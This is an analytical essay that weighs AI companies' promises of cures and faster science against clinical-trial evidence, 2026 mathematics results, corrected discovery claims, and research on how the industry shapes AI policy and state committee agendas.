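*Redefining drug discovery* reports that Insilico enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China in phase 2a, a small early version of phase 2. The standard measure is forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 milliliters in those on placebo. The improvement is striking because holding steady counts as success in this disease.

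The result is also uncertain. Insilico divided its 71 patients between placebo and more than one dose, so an even split would leave 24 or fewer in each group, and a few unusual patients could change a group's average a lot. Twelve weeks is short for a disease that lasts for years. The scientists who reported the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 cautioned that AI-discovered drugs had seen "similar levels of phase 2 trial failure as non-AI-discovered drugs".

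Insilico gave the first phase 3 patient a dose on 9 September 2026 and plans to treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks. If enrollment takes 16 months, as is now typical, the last patient will finish around January 2029. The trial would then take about 28 months, longer than Insilico says it needed to find the target and design the drug. A single-country trial may well enroll faster, but the 52 weeks of treatment are fixed.

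Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, has also reached phase 3 with GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. Its chief executive says this took less than four years. In a phase 1 trial of 96 people, the antibody stayed in the body unusually long, with a half-life of about 89 days, which could mean fewer injections. The company has planned two phase 3 trials with about 1,600 patients in total. AI seems to have improved a known type of drug here, which is useful but more modest than a new cure.

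### Drugs that fell out

Recursion Pharmaceuticals, an American company that bought Exscientia in 2024, has had the most visible setbacks. In May 2025 it ended three programs that had reached human trials. They were for a tumor disorder, a gut infection and a disease of blood vessels in the brain (cerebral cavernous malformation).

*AI in Drug Discovery* lists the third program, for the drug REC-994, among those that failed for limited efficacy. Its phase 2 results had looked promising, with lesions shrinking in half of the patients on a high dose and in 28% of those on placebo. But lesion size on a scan is a proxy for how patients feel and function, and Shaywitz warns that such proxies often mislead developers.

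Recursion has had better results with REC-4881, a drug it licensed from Takeda. Its AI had identified the drug's mechanism as a possible treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which hundreds or thousands of growths form in the bowel. After 13 weeks, the median patient's polyp burden, the amount of these growths, had fallen by 43%. The trial continues until 2027. Finding new uses for existing drugs like this one may be one of the quicker ways for AI to help patients, because the early safety work has already been done.

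BenevolentAI, a British company, had the most typical kind of failure. Its eczema treatment, BEN-2293, was safe in a 28-day trial of 91 adults but did not measurably reduce itching or inflammation. The company announced the result in April 2023 and cut 180 jobs. Schrödinger, an American company that combines physics and machine learning, had a less typical failure. It stopped a cancer drug in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients in phase 1.

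Ordinary drug companies have lists like this too, many of them longer. A few failures among dozens of candidates are to be expected. They would count against AI only if AI drugs failed more often than others or if companies had promised they wouldn't.

### Isomorphic Labs and its dates

Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-discovery company, has the largest gap between the money it has attracted and its progress in clinical trials. In January 2024 it signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that it valued at nearly $3 billion. It then raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026.

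Hassabis first said the company would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025. In July 2025 its president, Colin Murdoch, told *Fortune* it was getting ready to test drugs in people. In January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026. By 25 November the company had not named a candidate or given a drug to anyone.

A one-year delay is common in drug development, and a company that waits for a better molecule may be behaving well. But the delay undermines the larger forecast Hassabis made in April 2025, that disease could end within perhaps a decade or so. If Isomorphic's first drug enters trials at the end of 2026 and takes the usual 10 years, it will reach pharmacies around the end of 2036, more than a year after that decade ends. One approved drug is also very far from an end to disease. Hassabis must therefore expect both discovery and trials to get much faster, and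 so far his company has shown no sign of either.

### Do AI drugs succeed more often?

*The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the numbers from the most widely cited study, a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. They examined the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. The compounds included vaccines, repurposed drugs and ordinary drugs aimed at targets that AI had found. In phase 1 trials, 21 of 24 succeeded (about 87%), compared with 4 of 10 in phase 2.

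The 87% phase 1 success rate is well above the usually cited historical range of 40% to 65%, but it is based on only 24 drugs. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%, which includes the FDA's figure of 70% for all drugs. For phase 2 the interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so the results are consistent with AI having halved the success rate or doubled it.

Phase 2 results also look different depending on the comparison. Most reviewers call a 40% success rate typical. PitchBook, an investment data firm, reports the same 40% as an improvement because it uses an industry average of 29%, as BioSpace notes. PitchBook also counts just 10 completed trials, so it is probably comparing the same evidence with a lower benchmark.

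IQVIA has since made a second comparison, which its research director describes in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). It compared AI-enabled programs at small drug companies with other programs at companies of similar size, a better control than a historical average. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programs passed phase 1, a substantially higher share than in the other group. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few programs had finished phase 3 to analyze. IQVIA checked that each program really used AI, which made the sample more reliable but smaller.

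Two studies with different methods therefore found that AI drugs do better in phase 1 and about the same in phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a natural explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target helps people with the disease.

But the phase 1 advantage may come partly from the choice of projects. Andreas Bender, who led the paper that Shaywitz worked on, and his colleagues point out that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes this argument, and IQVIA's data fit it, since the largest group of programs used AI to design a molecule against a known target. A fair test would compare AI drugs with ordinary drugs aimed at the same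 targets, and neither study did that.

Equal performance in phase 2 suggests that AI isn't simply rushing weak drugs into trials, since more of them would then fail. A company that finds equally good drugs two years sooner has made a real improvement. But if AI produces many more candidates with the same odds, companies will need many more phase 2 trials, and the patients, doctors and money for these are limited. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) expects the main result to be congestion. That seems right for the next few years unless companies get better at choosing which candidates to test.

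Some experts blame the slow results on money and regulation. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reported that venture funding was drying up after more than $18 billion had gone into over 200 companies, and that experts saw little fault in the technology. A shortage of money can explain why companies start fewer trials or end promising ones early, but not why a drug like BEN-2293 had no effect on itching.

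### What doctors already use

AI has been far more successful in devices than in drugs. DeepTech's Chinese-language article *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* ("How Far Has AI Come in Treating Disease?", 2026) cites a 2025 *JAMA* study that counted 950 AI devices authorized by the FDA, 723 of them for radiology. The total has since reached 1,614.

Radiology suits AI for much the same reasons that predicting protein shapes does. Hospitals hold huge numbers of digital images in similar formats, and many of the questions have definite answers, such as whether a scan contains a nodule or where a tumor ends. Radiology AI devices help doctors see what is wrong with a patient now, but they can't predict what a new treatment would do, which is necessary for developing a cure.

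FDA authorization is also weaker evidence of benefit than it may seem. DeepTech points out that a model that correctly predicts past diagnoses has reproduced a pattern in old data, and that only a trial on new patients can show whether doctors diagnose better with it. The FDA also doesn't assess whether a hospital that buys the device will spend less.

The strongest trial result for a treatment that uses AI came on 19 August 2026, when Moderna and Merck announced that their personalized cancer vaccine had met its main goal in a phase 3 trial in melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The companies use an algorithm to choose which features of each patient's tumor the vaccine should teach the immune system to attack, and they give the vaccine with Keytruda, a drug Merck already sells. Moderna's shares rose about 177%.

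This may be the most important AI-related result for patients so far, and it deserves more attention than most of the drugs that companies advertise as AI-designed. It is hard to say how much credit AI should get, because a trial of the whole treatment can't separate the effect of the algorithm's choices from the effects of the vaccine technology and Keytruda. Primack and Rychlewski distinguish this use of AI, making decisions for individual patients, from developing drugs in general.

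Documentation is the other common use, and companies advertise the hours it saves. The faster trial reports that Anthropic's founders described to investors may bring real savings, but reports are a small part of a trial's cost. Salehizadeh says that running phase 2 and phase 3 costs the most. On one estimate, trials for a cancer drug cost about $671 million on average, including the cost of failed programs, and fewer than 5% of drugs get through all three phases. Fewer failures would reduce that total far more than cheaper paperwork, which would barely change it.

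Drug companies also now routinely use AI in their work. The FDA has received more than 500 applications with AI components since 2016. In many of them, the company used AI to work out a dose, analyze results or control manufacturing, so the figure is not a count of AI-invented drugs.

### Protein models and chatbots

The AI behind these drugs is mostly different from the kind that governments are arguing about. The companies used specialized programs for chemistry and biology, which can't write an essay or hack a computer. Nimbus did its modeling for zasocitinib in about 2016, and DSP-1181 entered trials almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rentosertib received a special US status for rare-disease drugs in February 2023, about two months after that release, so Insilico must have designed it before ChatGPT came out.

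AlphaFold is the most famous of the specialized systems. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and companies including Isomorphic use such predictions to design molecules. Tech executives often cite it as proof of what AI will do next. Shaywitz thinks this is a mistake, because AlphaFold had two unusual advantages. It could learn from reliable protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and proteins fold in similar ways across very different species. Alzheimer's research has neither advantage, because scientists can't freely experiment on living people and the human brain differs from a mouse's in important ways.

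This distinction weakens arguments on both sides. People who cite the lack of cures as proof that Amodei is wrong are judging him by tools he wasn't talking about, since his promise concerns a future general system that runs the whole research process. But a company can't cite rentosertib or AlphaFold as a reason not to restrict frontier models, because neither required one. Advocates of faster AI made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that slowing frontier AI would delay life-saving drugs. Primack and Rychlewski replied that "rhetoric" was "no substitute for results".

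The line between the two kinds of AI is getting less clear, however. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude used specialized protein models and other tools to design new proteins that attached to several targets. This is a small version of what Amodei described in 2024, with a general model doing the scientist's job and using specialized programs as instruments. If this becomes normal, slowing frontier models really would slow some drug research. So far it speeds up a step that was already fast. A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory still has to be safe, reach the right tissue and help a patient.

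### The ten-year claim

In November 2026, Amodei told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in less than a decade. People who work in medicine objected at once. Karl Lauterbach, the former German health minister, called the prediction impossible, and Constantin reports that doctors and a biotech executive also objected.

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such forecasts "complete BS". He said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms on analyzing 10,000 compounds and that none had independently produced a viable drug, according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. Leiden has a company to defend, but Vertex would also profit from an AI that worked. His evidence is narrower than his conclusion because it covers only the tools these firms had when Vertex evaluated them.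 "Independently" also sets a high bar, since a tool can be valuable while scientists still do much of the work.

The time it takes to test and approve a drug is a stronger objection. At the present median of 10 years, a drug that entered its first trial on the day Amodei's video appeared would win approval in November 2036, when the decade ends. So the claim holds only if the cures are already in trials or trials get much faster. A disease also becomes a relic only when nearly everyone who has it gets the cure, which takes more years after approval. Ray Dogum, who edits a trade publication and is enthusiastic about AI, still thinks it "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in 10 years (Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*).

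Amodei's side can reasonably reply that the 10-year median describes past drugs. If much more capable AI finds drugs with large effects, trials could be much shorter, as Amodei argued in 2024. Better planning could also remove some of the idle time in those 10 years, and regulators can approve a drug on early evidence and ask for proof later, as the FDA already does for some serious diseases. Past success rates can't rule out a sudden change in the rate of discovery, so it is overconfident to say "impossible", as Lauterbach did.

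The reply works better for some of the four diseases than for others. Trials could show within months that a drug works if it shrinks tumors dramatically. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to run long enough to see whether healthy people fall ill, and more computing can't speed that up. Doctors could avoid the wait if they had an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicted the disease. But Shaywitz, who worked on such signs at Merck, recalls how much evidence even a company's own managers needed before they would rely on one, and regulators ask for more. Gathering that evidence means following patients for years. A company that pays for this work also helps its competitors, so governments may have to fund some of it. AI companies that want faster cures could reasonably ask for that funding, and they would have a better case for it than for help with power stations.

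The two sides disagree about dates partly because they disagree about what holds medicine back. Amodei thinks it is mainly a shortage of talent, which AI could supply. Koller thinks it is mainly a shortage of measurements from people, which reasoning can't replace. Her view fits the trial record better, because more skill at designing molecules has not yet produced better results in phase 2. Amodei could answer that the AI in those trials only designed molecules, while the AI he envisions would also choose the experiments and invent new ways to measure. Robert Nelsen, a venture capitalist at Arch Venture Partners and one of the optimists, is somewhere in between. He told Axios that AI would fundamentally disrupt the industry once it had more data on cells and populations, faster regulation and, eventually, quantum computers, which is a lot to expect within a decade.

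If Amodei is right, the phase 2 figures should improve well before the approvals do, because a new drug can finish phase 2 within two or three years of entering trials. IQVIA's latest data showed no change in the phase 2 figures yet.

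## What has been delivered in science

Drugs take so long to test that the newest AI models could not yet have produced an approved one. Evidence of the models' effect on scientific research is available sooner. In his December 2025 letter to the White House about "the Year of AI and Science", Park wrote that OpenAI expected models to shorten research cycles in 2026 "from days or weeks to hours". By early December 2026, the gains in mathematics had far exceeded what Park promised, while those in laboratory science had fallen somewhat short.

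### Park's examples

Park wrote that an OpenAI paper documented his four examples. That paper, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), collects case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists and describes their contributions as "modest in scope but profound in implication". The cloning example comes from a separate study, *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), which OpenAI published two days before Park's letter.

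GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for cloning, which means joining a piece of DNA to a carrier and putting it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio carried out the changes, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. From the same amount of DNA, the final procedure produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard one.

OpenAI credited the 79-fold gain to "a novel mechanism", but its own measurements show that the mechanism contributed little of it. Adding two proteins that help matching ends of DNA find each other, which was the new idea, gave a 2.6-fold improvement on its own. The other change, spinning the bacteria down and removing half of the liquid before adding the DNA, gave a 36-fold improvement. Other researchers had already reported a similar step, done earlier in preparing the cells. OpenAI doesn't expect the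 protein method to replace the standard one for most purposes. The gain is in the number of clones, not the speed of the work. It helps people who build huge collections of DNA variants, but a laboratory that needs one correct clone can usually get it already.

The second example comes from Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory. Several years earlier, his laboratory had found that briefly exposing human immune cells to a sugar-like chemical produced many more cells of an inflammatory type, but was not sure why. He gave GPT-5 Pro an unpublished chart of the data. After 17 minutes, it suggested that the chemical stops cells from attaching sugars to their surface proteins, which weakens a signal that normally holds the inflammatory cells back. Unutmaz wrote that this explanation hadn't occurred to his team.

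Park told the White House that GPT-5 had then suggested an experiment that proved the mechanism. Unutmaz's laboratory had run that experiment years before and posted the result online, and he warns that GPT-5 may have had access to it. The result supports the part of the mechanism involving sugars, but his team had not done the experiments on the signal. Bubeck and colleagues include the case in their chapter on rediscovering known results. Park left out better evidence from the same case. Unutmaz asked GPT-5 to predict how the chemical would affect immune cells engineered to attack lymphoma, and it correctly predicted that they would kill more cancer cells, a result his laboratory had never published.

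The third example is a problem from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand questions. Suppose a set of whole numbers is chosen so that multiplying any two of them, or one by itself, and adding 1 always gives a multiple of a square such as 4, 9 or 25. Erdős asked whether the largest such set is the numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25 (7, 32, 57 and so on), which make up 4% of all whole numbers. Contributors to a website about his problems had an argument that no such set could exceed about 10.5%.

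GPT-5 proposed that a single number outside the pattern would tightly restrict all the others, and this idea cut the limit to about 5.5%. It made many errors when it tried to go further. Two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, then got the limit below 4% in the first of several cases and finished the proof. Park wrote that the researchers had been stuck on the final step. Sawhney and Sellke describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

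In the fourth case, about fusion, Park described experts supervising the model, and Bubeck and colleagues also list the work among examples of people and AI working together. All four cases are real, but in three of them Park made the model's contribution sound larger or more conclusive than the scientists had. Officials would have had to read the technical papers to notice.

### What 2026 brought in mathematics

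When Park wrote his letter, AI had a modest record on open problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a test of Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, and one of the mathematicians involved thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The results that followed in 2026 were of a different order:

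- In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).
- In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* called it the second solution ever to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians argued about where the proof came from, because Tristan Buckmaster had announced his own progress hours earlier. OpenAI denied all the allegations.
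- On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.
- On 24 November, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). One is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the standard way to find the best plan under a set of limits, whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about how short a path along the edges can join two corners of a many-sided shape.

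djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had fallen in the previous six months. The answer was 32, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The best earlier year had seen four. The ranking depends on how often papers mention a problem, which measures fame better than importance, but a different ranking would have to be very different to hide a change of this size. The count also weakens the suspicion that AI mostly finds odd counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of what people had found in the past decade.

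People still mattered in some of this work. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The hypothesis places certain points, called zeros, on the center line of a strip. Six weeks earlier, the best result on the problem had been one of the 372 that OpenAI released in October, in which its model ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip.

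The October release shows the scale this work has reached. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. OpenAI described 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which they estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, mathematicians' needs are a weak reason for the electricity grid expansion Park had asked for.

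None of this helps patients yet. In a blog post, *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) names no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for a calculation used throughout signal processing, but the gain is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He thinks practical uses will come once people understand the ideas in the papers, or if they leave the understanding to AI as well. That is reasonable given how earlier mathematics became useful, but he doesn't say when it will happen.

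### Laboratory science

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done by specialized biology programs. In laboratory tests, some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to each of the five targets OpenAI chose. Specialized programs still helped supply the sequences and choose among candidates. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

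An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs together. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance of at least one success, though the real odds probably vary a lot between targets. The result still goes well beyond the cloning study of a year earlier, in which GPT-5 adjusted a procedure that laboratories already used.

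How much AI helps ordinary scientists is harder to measure. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. The time savings are self-reported, and two of the three sponsors sell AI. Even if the estimate is right, saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would let a scientist do about a fifth more work, far less than if AI turned weeks of work into hours.

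About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. A longer backlog isn't a bad thing if AI helps scientists choose better ideas, but the survey didn't measure the quality of the ideas.

In *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), OpenAI also reports that about 1.3 million people a week, including students and engineers, use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. They send 8.4 million messages a week, an average of between six and seven each. The figures are evidence that many people find the product helpful, but they don't measure discoveries.

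### Corrected claims

In October 2025, before the company's successes in mathematics, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil wrongly announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post within days.

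The work was useful. One of the solutions was in a side remark in a 1961 paper that relied on an earlier German article, and GPT-5 translated and explained that article. A month later, Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, accurately described the ten solutions as the result of a literature search. If Weil had originally announced them that way, OpenAI would have had a respectable result and avoided embarrassment.

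In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth making. It compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and reported in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 that they had found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements, and others were small variations on known materials.

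On the same day as the GNoME announcement, scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with DeepMind, reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues spent weeks reanalyzing the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The robots had made real substances, but the software had misidentified them. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the 41 were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly way than the program had predicted.

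These corrections don't rule out AI finding materials, but GNoME produced a list of predictions, which DeepMind described as discoveries. Companies can blur the same distinction when they promise benefits to governments, and officials are less able than chemists to notice.

### Why proofs came first

OpenAI gave much of the explanation in the cloning study, where it wrote that AI had made most visible progress in fields where people can check ideas rigorously "without physical experiments". Mathematicians can write a proof as code in Lean, a program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. People then need to check only that the code states the right theorem, and that statement took nine lines for the October result on the zeros. Alpöge released his Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of code, far more than any person could read, and the organizations behind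 Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

OpenAI chose cloning for its laboratory test partly because it gives quick, clear feedback, which Shaywitz thinks AI needs. Each round took one or two days and produced a countable result.

Checking matters because AI's success rate in mathematics is not especially high. By Leech and colleagues' figures, OpenAI fully solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%, which is about the same as the share of drugs that get through all three phases of trials. But failure costs far less in mathematics. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, not counting the cost of building the model. Trials for a single approved cancer drug cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and failed trials take years and require patients as well as money.

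More computing power lets a company make more attempts at a proof and easily discard the failures, but it doesn't supply more patients for clinical trials.

The year's results in mathematics still help Amodei's case. He argued in 2024 that progress in biology depends mainly on talent, and talent is nearly all that researchers need in mathematics. Once AI models had enough of it, they solved within months problems that had resisted people for decades. The Riemann hypothesis result is evidence against skeptics who, as Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) put it, took the absence of a cancer cure as proof that AI is overhyped. The results also came from general-purpose models, unlike most of the AI-designed drugs now in trials, so companies can fairly cite them as a benefit of frontier AI.

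AI companies can't fairly cite the mathematical proofs of 2026 as evidence that cures are close. If AI becomes as good at biology as it is at mathematics, researchers will have better ideas about disease much sooner, but those ideas will still have to be tested, and many scientists say the backlog is already growing. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) promises that frontier AI can help "compress decades of scientific progress into years". That has happened in a good part of mathematics, but in medicine it depends on how fast people can run the tests, and the proofs provide almost no information about that.

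## Whether the pairing changes what officials and the public decide

A company that promises cures and also warns of dangers could affect a decision in three ways, whether or not its argument is sound. It could give officials information they lack, such as a test result showing that a model helps with biological weapons. It could change the questions they ask, so that a committee spends most of its time on how to get new medicines sooner and little on who should pay if a model does harm. And it could make the danger feel smaller, because people who have just heard about a cure for cancer may be less afraid of the technology that is supposed to deliver it.

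The cleanest test would be to show some officials both the safety pledge and the promised benefits, show others only one of the two, and compare their decisions, but no such experiment seems to have been published. Researchers have instead studied companies' submissions, officials' writing and the public's reactions to similar messages. The histories of particular bills add some evidence.

### What officials learn from companies

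US agencies must consider the written comments they receive on proposed rules, so these comments are an obvious place to look for information passing from companies to officials. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They excluded most comments shorter than two pages and duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of 13,698. They then used language models to identify every source commenters cited and checked the method against documents they had marked up by hand.

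A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

These figures are evidence against one theory of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues also think the figures conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

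Citation counts are a rough measure of what officials learn, however. When Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at parts of biological weapons work, no university could have cited that result, because only the company and a few government testers had it. A disclosure like that may be the most useful statement in a consultation but add at most one citation. The business group also includes every kind of company that commented, most of which probably don't build AI models.

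Companies' private knowledge is valuable because outsiders lack it, which also makes it hard to check. Roughly half of the business comments cited the company's own material at least once, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to work that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, but it is consistent with Park's December 2025 letter, which relied largely on OpenAI's own research.

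Tran and colleagues did not measure whether comments changed any rule, and the earlier research they describe is mixed. Political scientists have found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. But a study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Agencies may mention comments mainly to protect a rule in court. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, which a promise that AI may one day cure cancer does not contain.

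Companies also tell officials a great deal that they never submit in writing. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues at RAND and Harvard, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024, about how industry was trying to influence American policy on general-purpose AI. In 13 interviews the experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. In 9 they named information management, which means withholding facts that would hurt a company and releasing those that help it.

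The leader of an American think tank came closest to describing the pairing, saying that companies selectively share examples of responsible use, partly to suggest that regulators have less need to step in. If so, the examples are informative but unrepresentative, and officials learn little from them about how often the systems fail, even if every example is true.

The experts included one current and one former congressional staffer, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They were well placed to see what companies do but less able to know whether it works. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak rules than about the kind of capture critics suspected behind Altman's licensing proposal. Companies using regulation to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews.

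### Which questions officials ask

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other form of influence. The experts said that companies warn of an arms race with China, present safety and innovation as opposed, and prefer to argue about engineering details, where officials are at a disadvantage. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the most frequent narratives.

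This is quite different from the pairing in Amodei's essays, where safety is a condition of the benefits. A company that sets safety against innovation implies that every rule delays the cures. The interviews suggest that officials were hearing more of this argument than Amodei's, at least in early 2024.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a series of six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 that began with Altman's testimony. The 21 witnesses, who gave 15 hours of testimony, came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that participants used shared stories about what AI is and will become to support some kinds of regulation and to cast others as "everything from infeasible to anti-American". The choice of witnesses is a good reason to expect an effect on the agenda, since senators can question only the people who testify. But the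 senators chose the witnesses, and several senators had views on AI before the first hearing.

The best numbers on official agendas come from the states. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. For each sector, such as health or education, they gave a report zero points if it left out the benefits of AI, one if it mentioned them in passing and two if it discussed them properly. They scored risks the same way, so the maximum for each sector was 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks.

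| Sector | Points for benefits | Points for risks |
|---|---|---|
| Government services | 30 of 36 (83%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| Health | 23 of 36 (63%) | 17 of 36 (47%) |
| Agriculture | Some | None |

The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks across sectors, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. In health, the benefits they described included earlier detection of disease and drug discovery, which the companies also favor. The scoring probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it was, because the committees often discussed bias, misinformation and overreliance in general terms rather than by sector.

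The committees may not have needed companies to tell them about the benefits. Eleven of the 18 listed economic growth among their aims, so they were looking for benefits from the start. Fifteen said they wanted responsible governance, and Arkansas wrote that the gains would come only "when done safely and correctly". That is close to Amodei's argument, but almost any committee would write the same about almost any new technology.

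The committees' reports largely omitted the companies' most distinctive warnings. No report discussed AI systems that pursue goals of their own, a risk that 48% of the research literature in the comparison covers. Only 13% of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, against 57% of the literature. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been setting the committees' agenda, their warnings should have appeared alongside their promises. The promises appeared largely without the warnings, which suggests that the committees were drawing on a general enthusiasm for AI that many people besides these companies were spreading.

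### Did the companies write the AI Action Plan?

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a good test, because the government published both the responses asking for particular policies and the plan itself. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the responses a month before the plan came out. They read 45 closely and had a language model label the rest by type of sender and by one of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". The labels are rough, since two models agreed on the outlook only about 85% of the time.

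After discarding 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or vague, Carvão and colleagues were left with 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. The industry agreed on American leadership and on avoiding a patchwork of state laws, but disagreed about open models and how much governance is useful. Anthropic was the notable exception in arguing for safety. Carvão and colleagues list five main themes, none of them about cures: speed versus safety, state versus federal rules, infrastructure, ways for people to seek redress, and open models.

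After the plan appeared, *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compared it with the comments from 755 organizations. The table combines that comparison with the leading AI companies' requests.

| Request | Made by | Result in July 2025 | Another reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and permits for data centers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Granted, with looser environmental rules as well | Many other commenters asked for more power |
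| More use of AI by federal agencies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Granted | It suited a president who wanted AI dominance |
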